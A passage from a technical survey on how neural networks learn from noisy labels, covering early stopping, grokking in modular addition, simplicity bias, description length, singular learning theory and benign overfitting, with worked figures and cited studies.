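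### Choosing when to stop

A simpler approach is early stopping, ending training before the network memorises many wrong labels. A 2020 theorem by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak supports this for networks with one hidden layer. In *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, Toner and Storkey (2024) note that the result depends on specific assumptions about the data and that its stopping rule uses the way the inputs cluster. Clusters help because they make the shared pattern much faster to learn than the exceptions, as the ten-image example shows.

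In practice, nobody knows in advance when memorisation will begin, and a clean validation set may be expensive. Toner and Storkey instead measure accuracy on held-out examples whose labels have the same noise as the training set. For symmetric noise at rate τ, the two-class formula from the first section extends to K classes:

noisy error = τ + (1 − τK/(K − 1)) × clean error.

When the noise rate is below the usual limit of (K − 1)/K, the version of the network with the lowest noisy error therefore also has the lowest clean error. With ten classes and 36 per cent noise, the clean error is multiplied by 0.6, and a perfect classifier would score 64 per cent on the noisy labels. In a training run on MNIST with this much noise, the measured accuracies followed the predicted line closely.

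A noisy validation set is less sensitive to changes in clean accuracy when the noise rate is high. At 80 per cent noise, a one-point drop in clean accuracy lowers the expected score by only 0.11 points, or five or six images in a validation set of 5,000. The theory doesn't guarantee that the method works for other kinds of noise, but Toner and Storkey found it effective across several datasets and noise models, with six loss functions designed for noisy labels. The method cannot detect a systematic error that affects the training and validation labels in the same way, because a network that learns the error scores better on both.

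### What memorisation costs

Early stopping is useful only if further training lowers clean accuracy. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová tested this on 2,800 photographs of cats and 2,800 of dogs, all correctly labelled, plus 1,400 photographs of cars that they labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. They measured accuracy on 2,000 new photographs of cats and dogs.

In small or shallow networks, test error fell at first and then rose as the networks fitted the randomly labelled cars. But larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error after they had fitted every random label, and their error rose little afterwards. The results were similar when the researchers randomly labelled cats and dogs instead of cars, and when they used standard techniques such as data augmentation.

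They also worked out exactly when memorisation does harm in a kernel model. For random high-dimensional inputs and a linear rule, the similarity matrix splits into two parts. One part, of strength μ₁², lets the model carry information from one input to another. The other, of strength μ⋆², only adds to each input's similarity to itself. If a fraction ε of the labels are random, early stopping helps exactly when

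μ₁/μ⋆ > 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

The threshold is about 1.03 when 10 per cent of the labels are random, and 0.44 when half are. Above it, the directions in which the model fits the last wrong labels also affect its predictions on new inputs, so test error eventually rises. Below it, test error falls until the model has fitted every label. A kernel exactly at the threshold has the lowest final error in the family, and stopping any of the kernels early does not give a lower error than that.

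Even above the threshold, fitting the wrong labels can reduce accuracy only slightly. For one kernel that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová mapped in detail, the early-stopping gains they marked ranged from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. The theory shows that a model can memorise wrong labels without losing accuracy, but they leave open how large networks come to behave like a kernel near the threshold.

Fitting wrong labels can also harm large networks. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) trained ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise. Clean accuracy fell as the network fitted the wrong labels, and it fell more at higher noise rates. Size alone is unlikely to explain why this result differs from Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, or more than 200 per training image, while the largest networks in their main comparison had about 100 per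 training example. Their claim that large, deep networks don't benefit from early stopping probably holds only in some settings.

Test error can also fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. This can happen as training continues or as networks get larger. Ketha and Ramaswamy cite Stephenson and Lee's theoretical model of double descent during training, in which moderate label noise can cause the test error of smaller models to fall late in training. Stopping at the first rise could therefore miss a later improvement.

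### Grokking with corrupted labels

In some tasks, a network learns the general rule only long after it has fitted its training set, which is called grokking. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) studied this in *To Grok or Not to Grok* using modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock (modulo 97, 90 + 10 = 3). They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons on half of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers and replaced 35 per cent of the training labels with random ones.

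The outcome depended on weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Without it, the network fitted nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and still scored close to 100 per cent on new pairs. At a weight decay of 15, it scored 100 per cent on new pairs but only about 65 per cent on the training labels, because it gave the correct answers to the mislabelled pairs. It first memorised the wrong labels, then learned the rule, and finally lost what it had memorised. At a weight decay of 20, the weights shrank so far that the network eventually lost the rule as well.

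Boncoraglio and Zdeborová reproduced delayed generalisation in their kernel model by starting it from large random coefficients. A network can therefore learn the rule late without changing how it represents its inputs.

Doshi and colleagues could look for the rule inside the network because modular addition has a known solution. Each neuron's weights follow a cosine wave, so the inputs a and b produce cos(2πωa/p) and cos(2πωb/p), where p is the modulus and ω the neuron's frequency. The neuron adds these and squares the sum. The square contains the term 2 cos(2πωa/p) cos(2πωb/p), which equals

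cos(2πω(a + b)/p) + cos(2πω(a − b)/p).

The output weights turn the first of these terms into a score of cos(2πω(a + b − q)/p) for each candidate answer q. This score is highest when q is the correct sum. Each neuron also has a phase, which shifts its wave sideways, and the unwanted terms cancel across many neurons with different phases.

Periodic weights are a sign that a neuron contributes to the rule. In the network trained without weight decay, the neurons fell into a strongly periodic group and a weakly periodic one. When Doshi and colleagues removed neurons one at a time, starting with the least periodic, the network reproduced fewer of the wrong labels but stayed accurate on new pairs. When they started with the most periodic, accuracy on new pairs fell but the network still reproduced the wrong labels.

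### Recovering a rule from a network with 80 per cent wrong labels

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, studied addition modulo 113 with up to 80 per cent label noise. They used half of the 12,769 possible pairs for training, 20 per cent for validation and 30 per cent for testing. Each mislabelled pair kept one wrong answer, drawn evenly from the 112 possibilities. Their network computes

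f(a, b) = Wφ(Ueₐ + Ve_b) + μ,

where eₐ and e_b are vectors with a single 1 marking the input number, U, V and W are weight matrices, and μ is a vector of constants. The function φ is usually a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The networks had between 17 and 4,097 hidden neurons, and most runs lasted 200,000 steps, each using the whole training set.

Even at 80 per cent noise, the correct answer is more likely than any particular wrong one (20 per cent against 0.7 per cent). But each pair has only one label, so the network has to pool labels across pairs, which are connected by the addition rule.

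Accuracy on new pairs showed double descent as the networks got wider. It was worst near the width at which a network could just fit all the training labels, then improved. Narrower networks often gave the true answer to mislabelled pairs because they couldn't memorise every exception. Stronger weight decay moved the point of lowest accuracy to larger widths. More width did not always help. Networks with some other activation functions plateaued, and a network with U = V could not fit all the random labels because it has to give a + b and b + a the same answer.

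Even wide ReLU networks did badly on new pairs when the training labels were very noisy. Liu and Lu suspected that the networks had learned the rule but that memorisation of the wrong labels was masking it. They split each neuron's output weights into waves of different frequencies and found the strongest. They kept that frequency in the neuron's input and output weights and deleted the rest. The filtered network reached near-perfect accuracy on new pairs, even when 80 per cent of the training labels were wrong. A second network, made from the deleted frequencies, mainly reproduced the wrong labels.

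The filter makes every neuron periodic, but correct addition also requires the phase of a neuron's output weights to equal the sum of its two input phases. The filter doesn't set these phases, so it doesn't supply the whole rule. Liu and Lu found that the phases approximately satisfied this relation, though less closely as noise increased. In another test, they replaced the ReLU after training with a squaring function or a mirror-image ReLU. Accuracy on new pairs stayed the same or improved, and accuracy on the wrong labels fell. Both results are evidence that the network had learned the rule.

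The filtering method requires knowing that the solution is periodic. It also improved networks trained on clean labels, so removing memorised errors may not account for the whole gain. Because the neurons are nonlinear, the outputs of the two filtered networks don't add up to the original output. The method worked less well on a transformer. Keeping the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer reduced accuracy on the wrong labels from 100 to 36.8 per cent and raised accuracy on new pairs from 76.8 to 87.8 per cent.

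Liu and Lu then tried to separate the rule from the memorised labels by selecting whole neurons. They ranked neurons either by periodicity or by a measure that requires no knowledge of the task, the size of each neuron's largest possible contribution to the output. They kept the top-ranked group that did best on the cleanly labelled validation set. This improved accuracy, mainly when noise was light, but far less than filtering did.

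In wide networks, the neurons selected for the rule did not overlap with the smallest low-ranked group that could reproduce the wrong labels. Even so, the discarded neurons must also have carried part of the rule, because filtering only the selected neurons recovered much less accuracy than filtering all of them. This is compatible with the successful pruning by Doshi and colleagues, because their network was already almost perfect on new pairs, so pruning only had to remove memorised labels, not recover a hidden rule.

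### When wrong labels come first

Liu and Lu also found that, at the very start of training, their networks fitted wrong labels faster than correct ones. This happened with four optimisers and in both narrow and wide networks, and the gap was larger when fewer labels were wrong. This finding seems to contradict the usual account of early learning.

Their explanation compares how fast the average loss falls in each group. Let g_c and g_n be the total gradients from the correctly and wrongly labelled examples, and N_c and N_n the numbers of examples. For a small training step, the rates are proportional to

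s_c = g_c · (g_c + g_n)/N_c and s_n = g_n · (g_c + g_n)/N_n.

Liu and Lu found that g_c · g_n was negative at the start, so the two groups partly opposed each other, but both rates were positive. They argue that each wrong label gets a stronger push because there are fewer wrong labels.

Group size can't be the whole explanation. If the gradients within a group were similar in length but otherwise unrelated, the squared length of their sum would grow in proportion to the number of examples, and dividing by that number would remove the larger group's advantage. The negative term g_c · g_n also reduces the rate more for the smaller group. The network is more likely to fit wrong labels first if the gradients from the correct examples partly cancel.

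A possible reason is that each answer appears exactly once in every row and column of the addition table. No other pair that begins with 3 or ends with 4 has the answer 7, so a network that starts by linking each input number separately to likely answers gets no support for 3 + 4 = 7. If the training set labels this pair 50 instead, the correct examples 3 + 47 = 50 and 46 + 4 = 50 both support the wrong label. This happens more often when more of the labels are correct, which fits the larger gap at low noise rates. Liu and Lu did not test this explanation.

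Images usually have the opposite structure. Pictures of the same class resemble each other and share a label, so their gradients reinforce one another. The squared length of g_c then grows faster than the number of correct examples, and s_c is larger than s_n. Under the formula, either the correct or the wrongly labeled examples can therefore be learned first, depending on whether the gradients of the correct examples reinforce or oppose each other early in training.

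Liu and Lu report that wrong labels were also learned first on MNIST, but chance can explain those figures. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) point out that a network will match some wrong labels without memorising any. If its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, and it is equally accurate on correctly and wrongly labelled images, it should match about (1 − clean accuracy)/9 of the wrong labels by chance. The table below compares this estimate with Liu and Lu's results.

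| Noise rate | Epoch | Accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on wrong labels | Chance estimate for wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2.86% | 10.87% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 2 | 46.29% | 6.47% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 1 | 2.89% | 10.75% | 10.8% |
| 20% | 2 | 48.09% | 5.71% | 5.8% |

After the first epoch (one pass through the training set), the network did worse than random guessing on the true classes, which alone explains its apparent success on the wrong labels. This explanation doesn't apply to modular addition, where a network would match less than 1 per cent of the wrong labels by chance.

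These runs used all the training examples at every step, so each step repeated the push toward a particular wrong label. Liu and Lu expect the effect to weaken or disappear with small batches, because a step that helps the network memorise one batch of wrong labels usually doesn't help with the next.

Du and colleagues' transformer learned the correct answers to four-digit additions first, so arithmetic itself isn't the reason for the reversal. It probably did so because the leading digits of two numbers are a good guide to the first digit of their sum, which gives many training examples a shared pattern that is easy to find. Addition modulo 113 has no such pattern when each number is a separate symbol. Early stopping would be harmful there, because accuracy on new pairs improves only long after the network has fitted its training labels.

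## Why simple functions are more likely to be learned

Some of the networks in the previous section fitted every wrong label and were still accurate on new inputs, so they must have learned the true rule as well as the exceptions. One explanation is that far more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complicated ones. If so, training will usually end at a simple function, even when nothing in the training procedure favours simplicity.

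### Drawing weights at random

Different weights can compute the same function. For example, doubling all the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) measured how unevenly weight settings are spread over functions.

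Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one binary output. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. If every function were equally likely, billions of random draws would almost certainly all give different functions. But when the researchers sampled up to 10 billion random weight settings, some functions appeared many times. The frequencies fitted Zipf's law, under which the rth most common function has probability 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), or about 1/(89r). The most common function would then account for about 1 per cent of all weight settings. If the law held for even the rarest functions, the probabilities would span 39 orders of magnitude, though a sample of this size can show only about ten.

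The common functions were also simple, as a bound from algorithmic information theory predicts:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f. K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints its outputs. No algorithm can compute K(f) in general, so researchers estimate it, usually with Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by reusing patterns that appeared earlier in it. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the upper bound on P(f) by a factor of 1,024.

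The bound follows from a counting argument. At most 1,000 functions can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more. Anyone who knows the architecture could list them and then identify any one of them with ten bits, so a probable function has a short description. A simple function may still be rare, because the bound only sets a maximum probability. The bound also doesn't prove that a given network is biased, so the sampling experiments are needed to test that.

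### How strong the preference has to be

Even if random weights favor each simple function over each complicated one, they can still usually produce a complicated function, because there are many more of them. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, so each extra bit doubles their number. If the probability P(f) that random weights produce a function f falls as 2^(−K), it offsets this growth, and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. If P(f) falls as 2^(−0.9K), each simple function is still far more likely than each complicated one, but the functions of complexity 120 are together 1,024 times as likely as those of complexity 20.

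Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by changing the strength of the preference for simple functions. They used a ten-layer network with seven binary inputs and tanh, an S-shaped activation function. When the random starting weights are large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and the preference weakens. With ReLU the preference barely changes, so the effect depends on the activation function as well as the weights.

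When the starting weights had a standard deviation of 1 (before scaling), each level of complexity had nearly the same total probability. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this wasn't enough to offset the larger number of complicated ones. Mingard and colleagues then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs. On simple targets, the network with the weaker preference for simplicity made many more errors on the other 64. It typically learned functions more complicated than the target, while the other network typically learned functions simpler than the target. Both did badly on very complicated targets. A learner that chose uniformly at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

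They also trained networks to fit 1,000 MNIST images perfectly, with 0, 25 or 50 per cent of the labels corrupted. The networks with a stronger preference for simplicity generalised better when the labels were clean, but their advantage shrank as corruption increased. This makes sense because a function that fits corrupted labels is more complicated, so a preference for simplicity helps less in finding it. They could not calculate the full probabilities for networks this large, so the link to the seven-bit results is an analogy.

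The probabilities also help with the puzzle of random labels from the first section. Let P(U) be the probability that random weights fit all m training labels. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a theorem that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, limits the expected error ε on new examples:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ))/(m − 1).

With 10,000 labels in two classes and δ = 0.05, the expected error is at most about 13 per cent if the labels are structured and P(U) is 2^(−2,000). For random labels and the same architecture, P(U) averages 2^(−10,000), because the probabilities of all possible labellings add up to 1. The bound then rises to about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The theorem assumes that training picks among the functions that fit the data in proportion to P(f), which is only approximately true of gradient descent.

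### Where the extra weight settings come from

Simple functions are more likely to be learned in a ReLU network partly because unused neurons leave many weights free. Suppose a function needs only ten of the 100 neurons in each layer. If the other 90 always output zero, the weights leading out of them have no effect, so 9,000 of the 10,000 weights between two such layers can take any value. A function that needs all 100 neurons doesn't leave these weights free.

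In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) turned this into a guarantee for weights drawn uniformly from all those that fit the training data. If a small network of width w and depth d can represent the target, a larger network of width W and depth D fitted this way to n training examples has an error of at most about wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors. The bound depends on the small network's size, even though the learner is not given that size and does not search for it.

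The result extends to wrong labels, even if an adversary chooses which ones to corrupt. In the proof, Madhow and Wang add a component to the small network that produces a narrow spike at each corrupted example, which fits the wrong label and leaves the output for most other inputs unchanged. The component shows only that a compact solution exists, and the larger networks need not work this way. When a fraction ε of the labels is corrupted, the bound on the error is at least of order Wε. With a width W of 100, the bound is uninformative unless well under 1 per cent of the labels are wrong. The guarantee supports the idea that a network can fit wrong labels without harming its predictions on other inputs, but it is far too loose to explain accuracy at the noise rates in most experiments.

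Other models share this property with neural networks. Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, argues that it arises whenever someone builds a function at random from parts instead of picking one from a list with equal probability. He considers random trees of AND and OR gates over n binary inputs. Each gate that a function needs reduces its probability by at most a factor of about 8n. A function that is right on at most 90 per cent of inputs has a probability of at most 0.9^s of fitting s random examples. For images of 784 black or white pixels and a million clean labels, these bounds imply that a randomly built tree that fits the labels will probably be more than 90 per cent accurate if the true rule needs fewer than about 12,000 gates.

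### The cost of a rule and its exceptions

Minimum description length applies the same trade-off directly to the data. It favours the hypothesis that minimises the length of the rule plus the length of its exceptions.

Take 10,000 labels in ten classes, 20 per cent of them wrong at random. Listing every label takes 10,000 × log₂10 ≈ 33,219 bits. With the correct rule, one only has to mark which labels break it and say what those labels are. Marking them takes

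10,000 × (−0.2 log₂0.2 − 0.8 log₂0.8) ≈ 7,219 bits,

and naming one of nine wrong classes for each of the 2,000 errors takes 2,000 × log₂9 ≈ 6,340 bits. The total is 13,559 bits plus the length of the rule, so any rule shorter than about 19,660 bits, or 2.4 kilobytes, shortens the description.

The maximum length of a rule that still saves bits falls as noise increases, to about 640 bits at 80 per cent noise and zero at 90 per cent. The noise level at which it reaches zero, (K − 1)/K for K classes, is also the level at which averaging fails. More data allows longer rules, because the savings grow with the number of labels but the rule is stated only once.

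The calculation also explains how a network could memorise exceptions without losing the rule. Suppose P(f) is exactly proportional to 2^(−K) and the rule takes 5,000 bits. Functions that follow the rule and store the exceptions then have a total weight of about 2^(−18,559), compared with about 2^(−33,219) for functions that store all 10,000 labels separately. A learner that must fit every label would therefore almost always learn the rule and store the exceptions.

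The sum changes if the errors follow a second rule. An annotator might mislabel images at random but always choose the next class on the list, or might mislabel every watermarked image with a class that the image determines.

| How the errors arise | Marking the errors | Naming the wrong labels | Cost besides the main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 7,219 bits | 6,340 bits | 13,559 bits |
| At random places, with a predictable wrong label | 7,219 bits | 0 | 7,219 bits + second rule |
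| At predictable places, with a predictable wrong label | 0 | 0 | second rule |

In the second row, adding the second rule shortens the total description if the rule takes fewer than 6,340 bits. The correct class is still the most likely label for any new input, because nothing predicts which inputs will be mislabeled. In the third row, the limit is 13,559 bits, and the shortest description also predicts wrong labels for new watermarked images. When the teacher never carries, the faulty rule replaces the main one entirely. These calculations show only which description is shorter. A trained network may not find it, and one test of a graded version of this prediction failed.

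A preference for short descriptions can also lead a learner to extend a random error to other inputs. In the seven-example table from the first section, the wrong label was on 1010. The rule "first bit, except on 1010" can be written as first bit AND (second OR not third OR fourth), which needs three gates. The compound rule, first bit AND (second OR fourth), needs only two. A learner that must fit all seven labels and prefers fewer gates would choose the compound rule, even though it is less accurate on new inputs.

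### Volume around a solution

Programs are made of discrete symbols, but a network's weights vary continuously. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a version of the trade-off for continuous weights. It considers a Bayesian learner that starts with a probability distribution over weights and updates it on n examples. The free energy F is minus the logarithm of the probability that this learner assigns to the training labels, averaged over its starting distribution. For large n,

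F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss at the best weights and λ is the learning coefficient. A region of weights with lower free energy gets more of the learner's final probability.

The volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ, so the coefficient λ describes how quickly that volume shrinks as ε gets smaller. With a single weight w and loss w², staying within 0.0001 of the minimum requires w to be between −0.01 and 0.01, and λ is 1/2. With loss w⁴, w can be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, and λ is 1/4. In ordinary statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters. In networks it can be much smaller, because weights interact. For example, the loss (w₁w₂)² has two weights but λ = 1/2, because if either weight is zero, the loss stays at zero when the other changes.

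In the example with 20 per cent noise, nL is 13,559 bits for the correct rule and λ log n is 13.3λ bits, so the rule beats random guessing if λ is below about 1,480. Here λ log n takes the place of the program's length, but it grows slowly with the amount of data, whereas a program's length is fixed. The coefficient λ also depends on the distribution of inputs and on how the weights carry out the computation.

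A longer program can have a smaller λ in some directions. Suppose a program reads one of its own symbols and misreads it with a small probability ε each time. If it reads the symbol once, its output is wrong with probability ε. If it reads the symbol three times and takes a majority vote, that probability falls to about 3ε². Under squared error, the loss then grows as ε⁴ instead of ε², and this symbol's contribution to λ drops from 1/2 to 1/4. The code for the vote adds length and may add to λ elsewhere, but the example shows that λ, unlike program length, can fall when a program tolerates small errors.

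The preference for a small λ also weakens as data accumulate. Compare a solution with λ = 10 with a more exact one that has λ = 50 and a loss lower by 0.03 per example. At 10,000 examples, the simpler solution's complexity term is 368 lower and its loss term is 300 higher, so it has the lower free energy. At 20,000 examples, the differences are 396 and 600, so the more exact solution has the lower free energy. If the extra detail it captures is a consistent error in the labels, more data will make the learner adopt that error.

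This theory may not apply to the networks trained on noisy labels in the previous sections, for two reasons. It describes Bayesian learning, whose relation to gradient descent is not well understood. The formula also assumes that the number of examples, n, grows while the network stays the same size, whereas networks that memorise wrong labels often have many more weights than examples.

### Sensitivity in transformers

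For functions of bits, there is a measure of simplicity that needs no program or compression method. The sensitivity of a function f of n bits is

I[f] = Σᵢ Pr(f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped)),

where the sum runs over the n bits and x is a random input. It is the expected number of single-bit flips that change the output. A constant function has sensitivity 0, a function that copies one bit has sensitivity 1, and parity, which reports whether the number of ones is odd, has the maximum of n.

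*Trapped by Simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues (2023) in which transformers were more likely to learn functions of low sensitivity than LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one element at a time. The paper also credits this line of work with showing that transformers are robust to label noise. Later theoretical and experimental studies support the bias toward low sensitivity. This bias can be a disadvantage when bits in the training inputs are flipped, because the transformer may then learn a function that is too simple.

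Low sensitivity alone doesn't obviously explain robustness to wrong labels. In the four-bit example, the plain first-bit rule has sensitivity 1, the rule with an exception and the compound rule both have 1.25, and the lookup table has 1.5. A bias toward low sensitivity would therefore disfavor the lookup table, but unlike a bias toward fewer gates, it wouldn't distinguish between the rule with an exception and the compound rule.

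With more input bits, isolated exceptions hardly affect average sensitivity. For n input bits, changing one output in a region where all the neighbouring inputs share an answer adds 2n/2ⁿ. For 20 bits, 2,000 scattered exceptions add less than 0.08, although marking 2,000 exceptions among 10,000 examples takes 7,219 bits. A transformer could memorise all of them and still compute a function of low sensitivity. If it tends not to memorise them during training, the cause is probably the difficulty of learning isolated exceptions rather than the sensitivity of the final function.

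### Simple in which language?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, a problem that Sterkenburg and colleagues raise (see the first section). The usual reply is that the choice of language changes K(f) by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other. This constant hardly matters for very complex functions. But in the networks where researchers have measured the bias most carefully, each function can be written as a list of 128 binary outputs. That list takes only 128 bits, and an interpreter could easily be longer, in which case the bound is uninformative.

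Lempel-Ziv complexity also depends on the order in which one lists the inputs. In numerical order, the first-bit function gives 64 zeros and then 64 ones, which compress well, but in a scrambled order its outputs can look random.

Valle Pérez and colleagues found that P(f) was also related to the size of the smallest Boolean expression for f and to two measures of sensitivity. The measures broadly agreed but differed in which regularities they detected, and the researchers left open which one best captures real-world regularity.

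One could avoid choosing a description language by using the network itself as the language and defining a function's complexity as −log₂P(f), where P(f) is the probability that random weights produce f. The claim that networks prefer simple functions would then be true by definition. It is informative only if the functions that are likely under random weights are also simple by some independent measure and suit the tasks people care about. These conditions don't always hold. Addition modulo 113 has a very short description, but Liu and Lu's networks fit wrong labels more easily than correct ones at the start of training.

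### Whether the optimiser matters

If most of the weights that fit the data generalise well, almost any method of finding such weights should work. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* with several methods that do not use gradients. The most extreme, guess and check, draws random weights until a set fits every training label. They concluded that generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser. Similarly, in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, a 13-layer image network trained with 11 gradient methods and two others generalised far better than a linear model in every case, though results varied between methods.

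Guess and check is practical only for small training sets, because the chance of fitting all the labels by luck drops quickly as the number of labels grows. Its results are also disputed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) reports that Peleg and Hein found confounding factors in the experiments of Chiang and colleagues. In Peleg and Hein's own tests, gradient descent did better than guess and check, and widening the networks improved only the results of gradient descent.

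Alexander and colleagues then proved that the optimiser matters in a simplified setting. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix from a limited number of weighted sums of its entries. Low rank means that the entries follow a simple pattern. For example, a 10-by-10 matrix of rank one has 100 entries but only 19 free numbers. The learner represents the matrix as a product of several weight matrices, which is equivalent to a deep network without activation functions. Some of the results also allow activations such as tanh.

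As this network gets wider, guess and check gets worse until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. In the linear case, this is because each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms. With enough terms, the entries behave like independent normal variables, so fitting the measurements gives no information about the rest of the matrix. Gradient descent from small starting weights still recovers the pattern. Greater depth improves guess and check, because a product of many random matrices is close to rank one and random draws therefore already favour a simple pattern. With suitable scaling, guess and check becomes perfect as depth goes to infinity.

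This is compatible with the guarantee of Madhow and Wang because their networks use ReLU, which the theorem about width doesn't cover, and they draw weights from a fixed range instead of shrinking them as the network widens. Their error bound also grows with width. Architecture can therefore be enough to produce generalisation, depending on width, depth, activation function and the scale of the weights.

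Defenders of the architectural view accept that the optimiser also matters. Mingard and colleagues cite earlier work in which SGD learned functions with approximately the probabilities that random sampling predicts, and they found a close match in their own seven-bit network. They think the architecture's bias explains why large networks generalise at all, while the optimiser may explain why some generalise better than others. They also expect SGD to help networks learn useful features, and suspect that much of the progress in large language models comes from the optimiser's biases.

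With noisy labels, the optimiser also matters because gradient descent can be stopped before the network fits all the labels. Guess and check has no such early stage, and the volume of weights that fit all the labels gives no information about the path gradient descent takes to reach them.

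## Which solution gradient descent selects when labels are noisy

Counting weight settings shows which functions are common, but gradient descent follows one path through the weights. In a few simple models, researchers can calculate where that path ends when some labels are wrong. The endpoint depends heavily on whether the errors stay the same throughout training or change at every step.

### The smallest weights that fit every label

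On linear regression, gradient descent from zero ends at the zero-loss solution of smallest norm, as the first section explained. With one training input in each row of a matrix X and the labels in a vector y, this solution is

θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

The formula is linear in y, so if the labels are the true values Xθ* plus errors ε, the learned weights are the weights clean labels would have produced, plus Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε. This second term fits the errors, and it does harm only if it changes predictions on new inputs.

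Suppose each of 100 training examples has a strong feature, equal to its true class of +1 or −1, and a private feature, which is 1 for that example and 0 for all the others. Twenty of the labels are wrong. The minimum-norm solution gives the strong feature a weight of 60/101, or about 0.59. The private weights add about 0.41 toward the true class on each correctly labelled example and about 1.59 against it on each mislabelled one, so the model fits every training label exactly. The model correctly classifies a new example that has its own private feature, because it has learned no weight for that feature and uses only the strong one. But if new examples reused the old private features at random, and the classes were equally common, the model would misclassify one in ten.

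Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when a linear model has enough spare directions to hide label errors in this way. Up to constant factors, the label errors add

σ²(k/n + n/R)

to the squared error on new inputs. Here σ² is the variance of the label noise, n is the number of examples, k is the number of strong directions (those along which the inputs vary a lot), and R is the effective number of weak ones. If the inputs have variance λᵢ along weak direction i, then R = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which is simply the number of weak directions when their variances are equal.

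With 1,000 examples, ten strong directions and 100,000 equal weak ones, each of the two terms is 0.01. With only 10,000 weak directions, the second term rises to 0.1. The weak directions must also have little total variance, or the minimum-norm solution spreads the true signal over them too. The upper and lower bounds nearly match, so harmless interpolation in this setting requires many more directions than examples.

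### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Real datasets often don't meet this requirement. For example, the number of pixels in a photograph is fixed while the number of photographs can keep growing. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) therefore asked what happens to a method's error on a fixed task as the training set grows without limit. They call the overfitting benign if the error approaches the Bayes error, catastrophic if it approaches chance level (or infinity, in regression), and tempered if it settles in between.

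The one-nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the closest training example, is tempered. Suppose two classes are clearly separated and 20 per cent of the labels are flipped. With enough data, the nearest neighbour of a new input almost always belongs to the same true class, but its label is wrong one time in five, so the clean error is 20 per cent however large the dataset. A majority vote among three neighbours lowers it to 10.4 per cent, and a vote among eleven lowers it to about 1.2 per cent. If the number of neighbours keeps growing slowly with the dataset, the error goes to zero, but the method no longer fits every training label.

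Mallinar and colleagues found that networks trained to interpolation behave more like a single-nearest-neighbour classifier. When they trained a wide residual network to sort CIFAR-10 images into animals and vehicles, its clean error levelled off above zero as the training set grew. Across their classification experiments, the error of interpolating networks rose by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of label noise. Even when every input had the same correct label, an interpolating three-layer network failed to learn the constant rule if a small share of the training labels was wrong. Networks that stopped training early came close to benign behaviour, and on handwritten digits one epoch was enough.

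In kernel regression, how badly a model that interpolates noisy labels overfits depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues fall. If they fall as i^(−α) with α above 1, the model's squared error approaches ασ², where σ² is the part due to noise in the test labels and the remaining (α − 1)σ² is excess error. For the kernel that describes very wide ReLU networks, α is 1 + 1/d for d-dimensional inputs, so the excess is about σ²/10 in ten dimensions. The Gaussian kernel, whose eigenvalues fall faster than any power, overfits catastrophically. Slowly falling eigenvalues mean many weak directions of similar strength, which the formula of Bartlett and colleagues also requires. The kernel result relies on approximations from statistical physics, but it matched experiments on artificial data.

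Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether interpolating networks can be benign on some realistic tasks. Doshi and colleagues' modular addition network is a candidate because it memorised wrong labels with almost no loss of accuracy, but its task has too few possible inputs to test the limit of infinite data.

### Why fresh label noise favours flat solutions

So far, each example has kept the same label throughout training. Label-noise SGD instead adds fresh random noise to the labels at every step, usually deliberately and to labels that were correct. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) note in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* that practitioners use it as an extra regulariser when training with large batches.

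For a single example with output f(θ) and label y, the update under squared error is

θ ← θ − η(f(θ) − y − ε)∇f(θ),

where η is the step size and ε is a new random number, either σ or −σ. At zero loss, f(θ) equals y and ordinary SGD stops moving. Label-noise SGD keeps taking random steps of ηε∇f(θ). Their average is zero, yet they produce a steady drift toward flatter parts of the loss.

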